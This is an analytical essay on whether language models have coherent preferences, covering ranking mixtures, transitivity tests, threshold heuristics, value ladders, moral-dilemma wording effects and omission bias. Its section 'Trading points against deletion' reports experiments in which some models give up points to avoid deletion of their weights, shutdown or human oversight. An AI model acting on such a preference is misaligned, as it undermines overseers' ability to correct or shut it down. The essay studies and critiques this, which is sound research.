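The team tested the mixture on held-out pairs, a fifth of them at a time, to check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and there was little or no gain on cities and jokes. Chawla and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on cities and jokes to the models having close to one ranking on those tasks, but they also estimate that three models had about three or more rankings of the cities. Some of those extra rankings may not improve prediction.

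They also tried to recover rankings from artificial choices generated from known mixtures. They say this worked well for up to four rankings and less well for five, although the runs they describe used one, two, three and five. With five, the main ranking was recovered accurately but the rarer ones were blurred. Recovery also failed when many rankings were similar or when most choices were coin tosses. The fit allowed at most five rankings, so DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the ceiling and in the range where the method is least reliable. It is safer to treat that figure as a sign of many rankings than as a count of them.

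However, all the artificial choices came from mixtures, so the exercise doesn't show how many rankings the method would report if the choices came from some other process.

### One ranking with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single utility function, however noisy, can explain the choices. A single ranking guarantees strong stochastic transitivity if every outcome has the same amount of independent noise, but the Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single ranking.

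Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 3, 2 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 10. The Thurstonian formula then gives A a 92 per cent chance of beating B, and B a 58 per cent chance of beating C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92 per cent of the time, but A does so only 62 per cent of the time. The model in this example has one ranking, and the violation comes from its high uncertainty about C.

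People also violate strong stochastic transitivity when there is only one correct ranking. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which people judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. People picked the larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the one with a very different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so the condition would have required 85 per cent in both cases. Different shapes are harder to compare, and different kinds of people in a moral dilemma may well be too.

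Unequal noise can look like a mixture of rankings. In the example with A, B and C, the utility of C varies so widely that C is usually far above the other two or far below them. A mixture of two rankings that puts C first 40 per cent of the time and last 60 per cent of the time would reproduce these choices quite closely. DeepSeek-R1's rankings of Denver have this form. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single rankings in which every item is equally noisy, so we do not know whether the mixture would also predict better than a single ranking with unequal noise.

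Their results suggest that mixtures are not the only cause of the violations. On the Moral Machine, they found one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly four for GPT-OSS 20B. Yet with the wording and order held fixed, Gemma's shortfalls typically exceeded the noise-only level by more than GPT-OSS's did.

Unequal noise cannot produce a majority cycle, though, because the means still form a ranking. He and Natenzon show that the rate at which A beats C must also be at least as high as the lower of the other two rates, as it is in the example (62 per cent against 58). If GPT-OSS's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman persist over many repetitions, they would break both rules. Researchers should therefore count majority cycles separately from milder violations, which are compatible with a single ranking.

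### Why the probabilities in a mixture cannot exceed 2

Mixing rankings also cannot explain every cycle. A strict ranking of the clinic, the school and the library can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. If a model draws a ranking at random for each question, the probabilities of the three choices add up to the average number of choices that the rankings agree with, so their sum cannot exceed 2.

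The three rankings at the start of this section reach the limit exactly, since three times two-thirds is 2. A model that makes each choice in the cycle 95 per cent of the time has a total of 2.85, which is too high for any mixture of rankings. Adding noise to a ranking can't explain it either. A coin toss on every question gives a total of only 1.5, and each random draw from a Thurstonian model puts the three options in some order, so the same limit applies.

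The argument depends on the model drawing its ranking independently of the question. If the word "library" triggers one ranking and the word "clinic" another, the total can be anything up to 3. A rule that ignores differences below some threshold can also produce a near-certain cycle.

Researchers also need to account for the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how closely a model's output follows its own probabilities. At a temperature of 1 the output follows them exactly, and lower settings make the most likely answer even more likely. For a model that answers with a single symbol, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a two-thirds preference becomes 80 per cent and the total rises from 2 to 2.4. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so the cycle becomes certain and a true mixture would fail the test.

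Human choices mostly stay within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices by groups of people, many from experiments designed to find cycles. Twelve sets broke the limit, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce if every set came from a mixture of rankings.

Language models did much worse in a later experiment. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two wrongs was morally worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. The team used six sets of examples at different levels of severity and showed each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities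 of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, at a temperature of 1.

Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with any mixture of rankings, which is the best evidence so far against the idea that models draw from several consistent rankings. A single ranking predicted the more likely answer to every question in 36 sets, but in only eight of those was every such answer at least 90 per cent likely. A set can fail the mixture test by a small margin, however, so the 47 failures can't be assumed to be near-certain cycles. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time, and C over A 3 per cent of the time, the total is 2.01, just above the limit of 2, even though the model's usual answers follow the ranking A, B, C.

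Position bias may explain some of these cycles, because each set showed every pair in only one order. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or the places where no ranking fitted. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in models that judge other chatbots' answers. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed cycles in 4 per cent of cases when the three chatbots differed widely in quality, and in 8 per cent when they were about equally good. Cycles were more common when the order of the answers affected the judgements, but some occurred even when it didn't.

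The usual remedy, averaging over orders, can create structure that was not there. Wasson and colleagues found that Gemini failed the mixture test in all 12 of its sets but passed once they averaged the sets. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same moral ranking, with physical harm the worst wrong and disloyalty the least bad. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, so some of the rankings they report may not describe how a model answers under any one wording and order.

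The two sets of results are compatible, because several rankings can predict a model's choices better than one ranking does and still not describe them exactly.

### Passing the test does not prove a mixture

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) gives an example of a person who answers the same three questions in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the answers form a cycle, and in the other 34 they form the same cycle in reverse. Each choice in the first cycle has a rate of 0.66, and the three rates add up to 1.98, so the person passes the test even though their answers never follow a ranking.

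Pairwise rates also leave the rankings uncertain. A model that uses one ranking half the time and its reverse the other half picks each option in every pair 50 per cent of the time, as it would if it chose by coin toss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that the scores in a mixture of two Bradley–Terry rankings can be recovered except in special cases, but this assumes that the choices come from such a mixture.

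Birnbaum recommends looking at the pattern of answers within each round. With a language model, the researcher could ask all three questions in one conversation. Suppose the model draws one of the three rankings given at the start of this section and keeps it until the conversation ends. Its answers would then never form a cycle. If the researcher instead asked each question in a fresh conversation and grouped the answers in threes, a third of the groups would form cycles, because (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. A drop from a third to almost none when the questions share a conversation would support the mixture explanation, but not decisively, because a model that can see its earlier answers may try to be consistent with them.

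### Lotteries, votes and committees

Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament, but their formula describes a lottery, in which one ranking is drawn at random and determines the answer. If a majority vote among the same three rankings settled every question, the clinic would beat the school, the school would beat the library, and the library would beat the clinic, each by two votes to one every time, so the total would be 3. A near-certain cycle therefore rules out a lottery over these rankings but is consistent with a majority vote.

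A committee that changes its choice only when all its members agree cannot cycle, because each change it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. It has a preferential gap between the two toppings. Wentworth shows that committees of this kind, whose members can each veto a change, can represent any preferences that contain gaps but no cycles.

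If the three rankings of the clinic, the school and the library formed such a committee, its members would never all agree to a switch, so an agent already funding the clinic would keep funding it. An agent that drew a new ranking for each offer would accept a switch from the clinic to the library two-thirds of the time, and likewise from the library to the school and from the school back to the clinic. It could lose money on fees, like the job candidate in the money pump.

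Wentworth later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that this inertia is unstable. In the paper's example, one member prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while the other prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if the only route is through anchovy, the first member blocks the step from mushroom to anchovy, and the second blocks the step from anchovy to pepperoni. Both can gain if each gives up one veto, with some randomisation to keep the deal fair, and the committee then has a complete ranking. In a language model, training might have the same effect without any bargaining, by reinforcing whichever choices lead to better results.

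A forced choice between two descriptions cannot reveal inertia, because neither option is the one the model already has. Researchers could test for inertia by telling an agent that it is funding one project, offering to let it switch to another, and then repeating this with each of the other projects as the starting point. A model that works like a committee with vetoes would stay with whichever project it started with, while one that draws rankings at random would keep switching.

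## Reversals that come from rules tied to cues

A model that follows a trained heuristic should give the same answer each time a question is repeated, change its answer when a cue changes, and keep its answer when only the stakes change. Suppose a model picks the clinic over the school 20 times out of 20. If the researcher writes "health centre" instead of "clinic" and the model then picks the school every time, it was probably responding to the word. If it still picks the clinic when the school would serve a hundred times as many people, it is probably not weighing the outcomes. Noise would instead make the answers vary when the same question is repeated.

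### A threshold rule that produces a cycle

Imagine a model choosing between three rescue plans:

| Plan | People saved if it works | Chance that it works | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 110 | 55% | 60.5 |
| C | 120 | 50% | 60 |

The model picks the plan that could save more people, unless the chances of success differ by ten percentage points or more, in which case it picks the safer plan. It picks B over A and C over B, because the chances differ by only five points in each pair. But the chances for A and C differ by ten points, so it picks A over C. The rule involves no randomness, so the model makes each choice with probability 1. The three probabilities add up to 3, above the limit of 2 for any mixture of rankings.

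This cycle does almost no harm, because the plans save nearly the same number of people on average. A researcher can make the rule do more harm by raising the stakes. If C could save 1,000 people, it would save 500 on average, yet the model would still pick A. The researcher can also move the cue across the threshold. The model prefers A to a plan that could save 110 people when that plan has a 50 per cent chance of working, but switches to that plan when the chance is 51 per cent, although A saves more people on average in both cases.

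Changing the spacing removes the cycle. If the chances are 60, 57 and 54 per cent, no gap reaches ten points, so the model always decides by number and ranks the plans C, B, A. If they are 60, 50 and 40 per cent, every gap reaches ten points and the ranking is A, B, C. The model produces a cycle only when some gaps fall below the threshold and others do not.

A mixture of rankings would not predict this. If the model sometimes ranked the plans by number and sometimes by safety, B would be in the middle of both rankings, and no spacing would produce a majority cycle. Other sets of rankings can produce one, but the formula that Chawla and colleagues fitted doesn't link cycles to the size of the gaps. The threshold explanation is also easier to test, because a researcher who has found the threshold with one pair of plans can use the rule to predict which other plans will form cycles.

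### Do people use threshold rules?

The rule comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which tested whether people could be led into predictable cycles of preference. Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24. A spinner showed the odds without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart.

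Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed this pattern in a first session and came back for five more, in which they compared each pair 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction. One student chose each gamble over the next one 75 to 85 per cent of the time, but chose the last over the first 85 per cent of the time. Another described the rule accurately afterwards but still doubted that it could lead to inconsistent choices.

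Tversky also varied the spacing between the gambles with 36 other students. Thirteen met the criterion for a cycle with the original gambles. Only six did when the gaps in probability were wider, as a simple threshold rule predicts. But only eight did when the gaps in prize money were smaller, which the rule does not predict, because someone who ignores a small difference in probability should take the bigger prize even if it is only slightly bigger.

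Later researchers have disputed how many people have such cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) wrote that unambiguous evidence was lacking. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Tversky's statistical test contained an error, and that more accurate methods show significant cycles in three of the eight students. Across the replications it reviewed, about a quarter of participants made choices that were strong evidence against any mixture of rankings. Few people seem to follow a strict threshold rule, though. Birnbaum (2010) found that hardly anyone's choices fitted any rule of this family.

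Ranyard and colleagues compared the threshold rule with one that weighs every difference but gives large ones extra weight. The second rule fitted significantly better for about a fifth of participants. It can also produce a cycle among the rescue plans. Suppose a model scores an advantage in safety by squaring the gap in percentage points, and an advantage in numbers by multiplying the gap by four. A's advantage over B in safety scores 25, but B's advantage in numbers scores 40, so B wins. C beats B by the same scores. A's advantage over C in safety scores 100, while C's advantage in numbers scores only 80, so A wins.

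Narrowing the gaps in safety would remove this cycle too, so changing the spacing doesn't distinguish the two rules, but raising the stakes does. If C could save 1,000 people, numbers would score 3,600 against 100, and a model that weighs differences would switch to C, while one with a fixed threshold would stay with A. A cycle of this shape is only a first clue that a model is using a heuristic, and the researcher still has to check whether larger stakes can change the answer.

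### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues varied the stakes systematically. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing a single property. The seven versions form a ladder from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders for which the judgment of a second model, GPT-5.5, matched the intended order, and tested 16 model configurations, some of which could reason before answering.

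Each model first compared the steps of a ladder with one another. It then compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, making each comparison 20 times. If a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth, the fifth should beat any statement at least as often as the fourth does. The seven steps' win rates against one statement form a curve that should never fall. Each model produced 3,000 such curves.

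When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. Yet only 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. The models were still responding to the ladders, since 77.2 per cent of the curves had a statistically significant upward trend.

The dips were more common in some subjects. When the models answered without reasoning, 38 per cent of curves were unbroken on personal freedom and 40 per cent on religion, compared with 68 per cent on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would have affected all subjects equally. They suggest a version of the imitation explanation, in which people disagree more about religion and freedom and the models have reproduced the contradictions in their training data.

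But disagreement of that kind wouldn't by itself make a curve dip. Suppose the model imitates a different person each time, and the people disagree about almost everything but all prefer the fifth step to the fourth. Anyone who ranks the fourth step above some other statement must also rank the fifth above it, so the fifth wins at least as often. If a few people prefer the fourth step, the win rate can fall from the fourth step to the fifth by no more than their share of the population. For a model that picks the fifth step over the fourth 97 per cent of the time, the curve could dip by at most three percentage points, apart from noise. A larger dip would rule out a random mixture of rankings.

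Ajayi and colleagues also mention that each comparison might trigger a different heuristic response to the framing. For example, a ladder about a clinic might go from "treats common illnesses" to "treats common illnesses and performs surgery". A model might choose the second clinic when comparing the two. But when the alternative is a new library, the word "surgery" might bring up an association with danger, and the model might choose the library. A researcher could test this by describing the same improvement without the word.

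### What an unbroken curve measures

Ajayi and colleagues' measure passes any curve that never falls, including a flat one, which affects what we can infer from the 59.5 per cent. A model that always prefers the ladder statement, or never does, gets full marks even if the steps have no effect on its choices. The top scorer, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed on 80.1 per cent of its curves, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves had a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. At least 22 per cent of its curves therefore passed without a significant upward trend.

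An indifferent model can score close to 0 or as high as 100 per cent. If it tossed a fair coin for every answer, it would have an unbroken curve only about 0.2 per cent of the time, because seven random win rates are unlikely to come out in order. If it always answered "A", it would choose the ladder statement in half the trials at every step, since the team reversed the order half the time. All its curves would then be flat, and so unbroken, and it would score 100 per cent.

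Random choice probably doesn't explain these reversals, because the team set the sampling temperature to zero. But that setting also makes near-ties look like firm preferences. If a model gives the ladder statement a probability of 51 per cent at one step and 49 per cent at the next, it will switch from always choosing the statement to never choosing it. The team describe checks that would help, such as counting the curves that cross the halfway line more than once, but don't report the results.

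The contrast between 97.3 and 59.5 per cent also exaggerates the problem, because the first figure is the share of single answers that were right and the second is the share of whole curves without a fault. In 15 configurations, the team counted the ladders on which a model correctly answered all 42 questions about the order of the steps, and found 817 out of 1,500, or 54 per cent. By this all-or-nothing standard, the models were no more consistent within ladders than across them.

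Some models still have a real gap between ordering ladders and keeping curves unbroken. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ordered 70 of the 100 ladders perfectly but kept only 41.3 per cent of its curves unbroken. It evidently could rank the steps against each other but often failed to apply that ranking when the alternative was something else. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, had the opposite gap. It ordered only 12 ladders perfectly but kept 58.2 per cent of its curves unbroken.

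The average also includes a base model, GLM-4.5 Base, which scored 10.1 per cent. Without it, the average rises to 62.8 per cent. The team measured this model's preferences from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. If the team used those probabilities directly, exact ties would be rare, and a negligible dip would make a curve fail that would have passed as flat in another model. The paper does not make clear why the model scored so low. An appendix attributes the score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but 87.4 per cent of the model's curves passed the test for an upward trend.

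The differences between subjects are based on very little data: one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species. The subjects may also differ in how often the curves are flat. If statements about life and species beat almost every alternative, a model would pass those ladders without having to judge the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 100 per cent on them. Comparing upward trends by subject would show whether it was following the steps or always giving the same answer.

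### Trading points against deletion

Ladders test whether a model responds when an outcome improves. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether a model gives up something it has been told to pursue when the penalty to itself rises. They told each of eight models that it was playing a game in which it should pick 1, 2 or 3 and would score that many points. In five scenarios, picking 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight, or a chance that the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) would be deleted. In a sixth, picking 2 brought a reward of free time. The penalty or reward had 11 levels of intensity, from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

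Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 26 showed no trade-off and 17 a weak one. Only five met the team's standard for coherent preferences:

| Model | Cost of picking 3 | Level at which the model stops usually picking 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Restricted capabilities | About 5, gradually |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chance of deletion | About 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Chance of deletion | Between 0 and 1 |
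| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chance of deletion | Between 4 and 5 |
| GPT-4o | Less computing power | About 2 |

A model that maximises expected utility without noise should change its answer at a single point, so a sharp switch is at least as good a sign of genuine weighing as the gradual change in the first row, which Mikaelson and colleagues take as the best evidence. Each level in the deletion scenario adds ten percentage points to the risk. If deletion is as bad as losing *d* points, picking 3 at a risk of *p* is worth 3 − *pd*, and the safe choice is worth 2. The model should therefore switch when *p* reaches 1/*d*. Sonnet 4.5 switched between 40 and 50 per cent, which puts its *d* between 2 and 2.5 points. Opus 4.1 avoided even a 10 per cent risk, so its *d* would have to be more than 10.

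The same switch could come from a rule such as "avoid a risk of 50 per cent or more". A researcher could test this by making the risky choice worth ten points. A model that valued its survival at 2.5 points would then accept certain deletion, because the extra eight points would be worth more than its survival, while a model following the rule would still switch at 50 per cent.

Opus 4.1's other answers look more like the product of a heuristic. It refused any risk of deletion, but the threat of the longest shutdown imaginable never changed its choice. If it wanted to keep existing, both threats should have affected its choices. But it might regard a shutdown as harmless because its weights would survive, so the contrast doesn't settle whether it was following a heuristic. Mikaelson and colleagues think that safety training has left the Claude models with reactions triggered by particular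 threats.

In the gradual case, the prompt for restricted capabilities, as printed in the paper, explains its scale in terms of how long a shutdown would last. Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have been responding to a mix of two threats, restriction and shutdown.

The "weak" group also includes some strong responses. In five of its 17 combinations, the model always made its usual choice at one level and never made it at another. Sonnet 4.5, for example, did this for restrictions, computing power, oversight and shutdown. These cases were classed as weak because the change was neither smooth nor consistently in one direction as the drawbacks increased, which may make them poor evidence of a single utility function.

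### No preference, or obedience?

Mikaelson and colleagues say that the 26 combinations with no trade-off show no detectable preference structure. But the prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points. A model that always picks 3 is doing what it was told, and its choices perfectly fit a utility function in which utility equals points. It could be making no trade-off because it has no view about deletion, because it gives instructions more weight than avoiding deletion, or because it doesn't believe that typing a digit will delete it. That disbelief seems reasonable, since the researchers had no means of carrying out the threats.

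A researcher could separate these possibilities by changing the instruction. If the prompt gave the scoring rules but no goal, an obedient model would be free to avoid deletion. If the model still always picked 3, obedience to a stated goal could not explain the choice. The researcher could then drop the points and ask whether the model would rather be deleted or not. A model that always avoids deletion when no points are at stake, but never does when it would lose even one point, is coherently ranking points above survival.

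In one variation, the team told the models that this was the final round. If a model avoids shutdown only to score in later rounds, it should stop avoiding it in the last one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed, which is evidence against that explanation. GPT-4o's aversion to oversight grew, with its switching point falling from 7.3 to 3.8, and Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 less often. It's hard to see why a model trying to score points would become more cautious when it had no future points to protect. The prompt had "FINAL" in capitals, which may have acted as a cue for danger.

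GPT-5's results are only weak evidence that it was playing for later points. The effect of restrictions on its choices was no longer statistically significant in the final round, but the estimate fell only from 0.20 to 0.16. The team collected ten answers per level in this variation, rather than 50, so even an unchanged effect would probably have just missed significance.

### Labels and wording in moral dilemmas

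The clearest cues are those unrelated to the outcomes. Oh and Demberg gave four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 the Moral Machine dilemmas about a runaway car, presenting each dilemma in 16 formats. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B changed 53 per cent of its answers and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B changed 20 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6 per cent of the dilemmas, and Llama 2 7B never did.

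Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.6. A model that picks one option 90 per cent of the time will give different answers to two identical questions 18 per cent of the time. But when the team put a double bar between the instructions and the cases, the 70B model changed only 11 per cent of its answers. Chance should change no more than about 11 per cent, so the new labels had a real effect.

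Llama 2 7B seems to have been following a rule about labels. In one format, which used letters and told the model never to begin its reply with "I", it changed 97 per cent of its answers from the original format, whereas choosing at random would have changed about half. It had mostly picked "Case 1" in the original format and now always picked "(B)", so its answers, though firm, had almost nothing to do with who would die.

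The 70B model is harder to interpret. Oh and Demberg also gave it easy questions, in which the car could either kill the pedestrians or spare them. On average, it spared them 99 per cent of the time with the "Case" labels and 94 per cent with letters. Among the dilemmas, its answers were most stable when it chose between more and fewer lives, or between people and pets. Oh and Demberg conclude that such models can follow the task but cannot reason reliably about conflicting values. The answers are also consistent with a model that has some real preferences and a habit tied to the labels, which sways close decisions as position bias does. If so, the label effect should disappear in more lopsided dilemmas, such as two lives against 20.

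Some changes of wording are more than cues because they change the question. In one format, Oh and Demberg asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", and the 70B model changed 14 per cent of its answers. Someone with settled values might answer those two questions differently. Changing the labels is a cleaner test, because nobody could have a good reason to save different people when "Case 1" becomes "(A)".

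*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that large models often overreact to particular features of the language, yet hardly change their judgements in situations where people change theirs substantially. The paper suggests that the models respond to sentence structure and have not learned the moral reasoning behind people's judgements. Firm values would not explain why phrasing sways these models so easily, though a model with firm values may have good reason to hold steady where people waver.

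## How a model's inconsistencies compare with human biases

Psychologists have studied human inconsistencies for decades, and their findings can help test whether a model's inconsistencies come from imitating human text. If they do, the model should show the same biases as people, in the same direction, at roughly the same size and under the same conditions, and it should lack biases that people lack. The base model should already have the human biases, before any post-training. How closely the sizes should match depends on how the model imitates.

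Suppose 60 per cent of people would rather let a harm happen than cause an equal one. A model that imitates a different person each time would choose to let the harm happen 60 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the most common human answer would choose this every time, so it would seem much more biased than people. An exaggerated human bias can therefore come from imitation. A bias that people lack, or one that runs the opposite way, is much harder to explain as imitation.

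### Imitating the majority

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Each life was a story of a few paragraphs about someone's work, family, hobbies and death, with details such as income and age at death varied at random. The prompt told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American, so the experiment shows how well the model can imitate people when asked, but not whether it does so by default.

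Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about two-thirds of the time, with a correlation of 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's choice therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30 per cent of the time, and that in a typical pair of lives, 80 per cent of people truly prefer one and 20 per cent the other. The random answers shift the split to 71 to 29. Two people will then agree 0.71² + 0.29², or 59 per cent, of the time, while someone who always names the more popular life will agree with 71 per cent of people. GPT-5.4 seems to come close to always naming the more popular life. The team estimates that it picks the life most people truly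 prefer in 86 per cent of pairs when it answers immediately and 92 per cent when it reasons, and both margins of error include 100 per cent.

GPT-5.4 was no better at imitating particular people. The team told it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another run added the respondent's views on subjects such as money, work and risk, but neither noticeably improved the results. The model appears to have learned what people prefer overall without learning much about how preferences vary from person to person. The same may be true of Gemma 4 31B, whose single ranking on the Moral Machine resembled the most common human one.

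GPT-5.4 also matched people fairly well on how much income they would give up for a longer life or an easier job. When it answered immediately, its trade-offs were within 50 per cent of theirs. The order of the stories slightly affected people's choices, but it affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as much and in the opposite direction. Copying the majority can exaggerate a bias but can't reverse it, so this order effect probably has another source. When the model reasoned first, the effect ran in the same direction as people's and was 1.7 times as large.

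### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whose experiments are the source of the roommate example, compared people and models on moral questions. In the first of four studies, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide.

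In the first group, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. People have this bias too, so a model that copies the majority might well exaggerate it.

Some figures that 404 Media gives for questions about helping others are harder to explain as exaggerations of a human bias. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing. People had little or no preference for inaction on these questions, so the models had hardly anything to exaggerate.

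Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of 218 dilemmas. In one of them, you have hit a deer with your car and a friend can kill it to end its pain. In one version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will give it. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias. Among eight models, the rate ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

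These rates may include another bias, because "no" always means inaction in this test. Adding two questions would separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no":

| What determines the answer | Friend waiting: tell them to do it? | Friend waiting: hold back from telling them? | Friend about to act: stop them? | Friend about to act: let them go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
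| Wants the deer's pain to end | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wants the deer to live | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefers inaction | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prefers the word "no" | No | No | No | No |

Lee and colleagues asked only whether to tell the friend to do it and whether to stop them. A preference for inaction and a preference for saying "no" would both lead to "no" on each question, so the answers can't distinguish between them.

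The rates also depend on the choice of dilemmas. The team had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the dilemmas on which at least two of them firmly disagreed. On average, the eight models answered "no" to both versions of about 30 per cent of these dilemmas and about 12 per cent of the rejected ones. A tendency to answer "no" would produce this difference if it had most effect when the arguments were evenly balanced. The team did not test people on the same dilemmas, so the results can't show whether the models exaggerate a human bias.

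### A habit of answering "no"

In their second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The models again preferred inaction more than the 474 human participants did. Unlike the participants, most of the models also leaned towards "no" regardless of which decision it meant. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

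The third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The wording of the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

A model that copies the majority's answer could turn a small human shift into a larger one, but probably not one as large as 33.7 points. Suppose the rewording lowers people's support for an option by 4.6 points in every dilemma. The majority would change sides only in dilemmas where support started between 50 and 54.6 per cent, so the model would change its answer only in those. For the model's average shift to reach 33.7 points, about a third of the dilemmas would have to start in that narrow range.

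Models' bias in answering survey questions also runs in the opposite direction from people's, which is evidence against imitation. People tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models lean towards "no", even where "no" means agreement. When the English questions offered "yes" and "no" as answers instead of neutral letters, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

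A model might answer "yes" because it favors that word, the position of that option, or approving what is proposed. Huang separated these effects in newer models by reversing the order of the options, asking whether the model opposed a course of action as well as whether it approved, and replacing "yes" and "no" with letters or symbols. Each effect has a score from −1 to 1, where a negative score means the model favored "no", the last option or rejection.

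Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total pull of −0.91 in the ordinary format with "yes" printed first. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. When Huang used letters to measure the pull towards endorsing or rejecting a proposal, it was close to zero. The model therefore favoured the word "no" and the last option in the list but had no general tendency to reject proposals, which is very close to a pure trained heuristic.

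By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off had little bias towards either word, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing the proposal. This bias persisted when letters or symbols replaced the words, and it looks more like the human habit of agreeing. A researcher who only swapped "approve" for "oppose" would have missed it, because that test doesn't separate a bias towards endorsing from a bias towards the word.

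### What fine-tuning contributes

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained further on millions of choices people made in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

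Simple imitation would produce the opposite pattern. The base model would have the biases because it learned to predict human text, and Centaur would have at least as much omission bias as people do because it learned to predict human choices. Training on ratings could produce the pattern the team found. If raters liked cautious answers, and those answers often began with "no", training would reinforce both caution and the word "no", whether or not anyone intended it. The chatbot could then use "no" even in questions where it isn't the cautious answer.

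The comparison needs care because a base model may not respond sensibly to a question with two fixed answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models for this reason. A base model that answers nearly at random will appear unbiased whatever it has learned. Researchers could check for this by first giving the model easy questions in the same format, such as whether to accept a small inconvenience to save a life.

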